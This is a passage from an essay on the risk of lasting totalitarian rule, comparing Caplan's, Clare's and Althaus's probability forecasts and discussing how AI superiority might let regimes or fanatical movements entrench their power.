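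Death counts also leave out much of the harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to North Korea's government, but describes most of the country's 26 million people as living in misery. Nearly half the population is malnourished, the state indoctrinates people from early childhood, and South Koreans are more than twenty times richer. With each further decade of such rule, North Koreans together spend about 260 million more years living under it. A regime that no one could overthrow might do most of its harm through these living conditions rather than through killing.

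### Forecasts of lasting totalitarian rule

Several writers have estimated the chance that a totalitarian regime will last for a very long time. None estimates how long mass killing would last, so a forecast of lasting atrocities would have to include the chance that such a regime would go on killing. The writers also answered different questions.

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | When it would begin | Probability |
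|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Caplan | A totalitarian world government lasts at least 1,000 years | Within 1,000 years | 5% |
| Stephen Clare | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | Within about a century | 0.3% |
| David Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a significant part of the future and causes suffering on an enormous scale | No limit given | Perhaps more than 1% |

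#### Caplan

Caplan's forecast comes from his chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He admitted that it involved a lot of guesswork. AI was not the reason for his forecast. In an Econlib post that year, he wrote that of all the dangers in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause.

Caplan's estimate depends heavily on whether other countries survive. 80,000 Hours quotes it as 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall during the thousand years, and 25 percent if it falls to one. Given his overall estimate of 5 percent, these figures imply that he put the chance of a single world state at no more than about 20 percent, since 20 percent of 25 percent is already 5 percent.

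This supports the view that outside competition is an important check on totalitarian rule, though for Caplan that competition is only partly military and includes the example that free countries set. A regime that had decisive AI superiority but left its neighbours independent would fall somewhere between his two conditions.

Genetic screening changes his estimate far less. It would be 3 percent if parents could cheaply screen embryos for personality traits and were free to choose, and 10 percent if the government extensively regulated the technology.

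#### Clare

Clare's estimate for 80,000 Hours multiplies three steps. He gives a 25 percent chance that future technology, particularly AI, will make entrenchment technically possible, a 25 percent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent

This is far lower than Caplan's 5 percent mostly because his forecast covers a longer period. Spread evenly over ten centuries, it is about 0.5 percent per century. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, particularly if AI creates most of it in the next hundred years, but the two men still disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

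Clare puts the last step, which matters most here, at 5 percent, partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. Decisive AI superiority would make that resistance futile, so a regime that already had it would have a much higher chance of success. If that chance were, for example, 50 percent and the other two steps stayed the same, the total would be about 3 percent. But the probabilities of the other two steps would also be different for such a regime.

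The estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. Before 80,000 Hours revised the published article in response to feedback, the calculation used slightly different steps, with chances of 10, 3 and 1 percent, and came to about 1 in 30,000. The current figure is roughly a hundred times higher, although no step's probability rose by more than about a factor of eight. Multiplying several guesses compounds their errors, and Clare says he is very uncertain about all the numbers.

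80,000 Hours gives higher priority to a broader danger, the use of AI to concentrate power in very few people. Its *Extreme power concentration* ranks this among the world's most pressing problems and describes some of the mechanisms behind it as fairly likely. This does not contradict Clare's low estimate, because rule by a few people need not be totalitarian or murderous.

#### Althaus

David Althaus, who co-wrote *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, suggested in response to Clare's original figure that the risk might exceed 1 percent. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or even most of the future. His estimate covers a regime that permanently holds a smaller but still significant part.

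Clare expected most countries to oppose a rising totalitarian power because its dominance would harm them all. Althaus doubts this, since autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did. He puts the autocracies' share of world output at around 20 to 25 percent and thinks a coalition of them might keep that share. Autocracies have little ideology in common, though, and the alliance that beat Hitler broke up soon after his defeat.

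According to the later essay, fanatical movements start from a weak position, reason badly and struggle to build broad coalitions, but they also have devoted followers, will use methods that their rivals reject, and have often done well in times of upheaval. The essay suggests that the world could remain divided indefinitely, with fanatics using superintelligent AI to secure their own part of it.

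In that scenario, the fanatics would need only defences strong enough to deter an attack, like North Korea's today, rather than decisive AI superiority. This condition is easier to meet than the argument's third premise, and several regimes could meet it at once.
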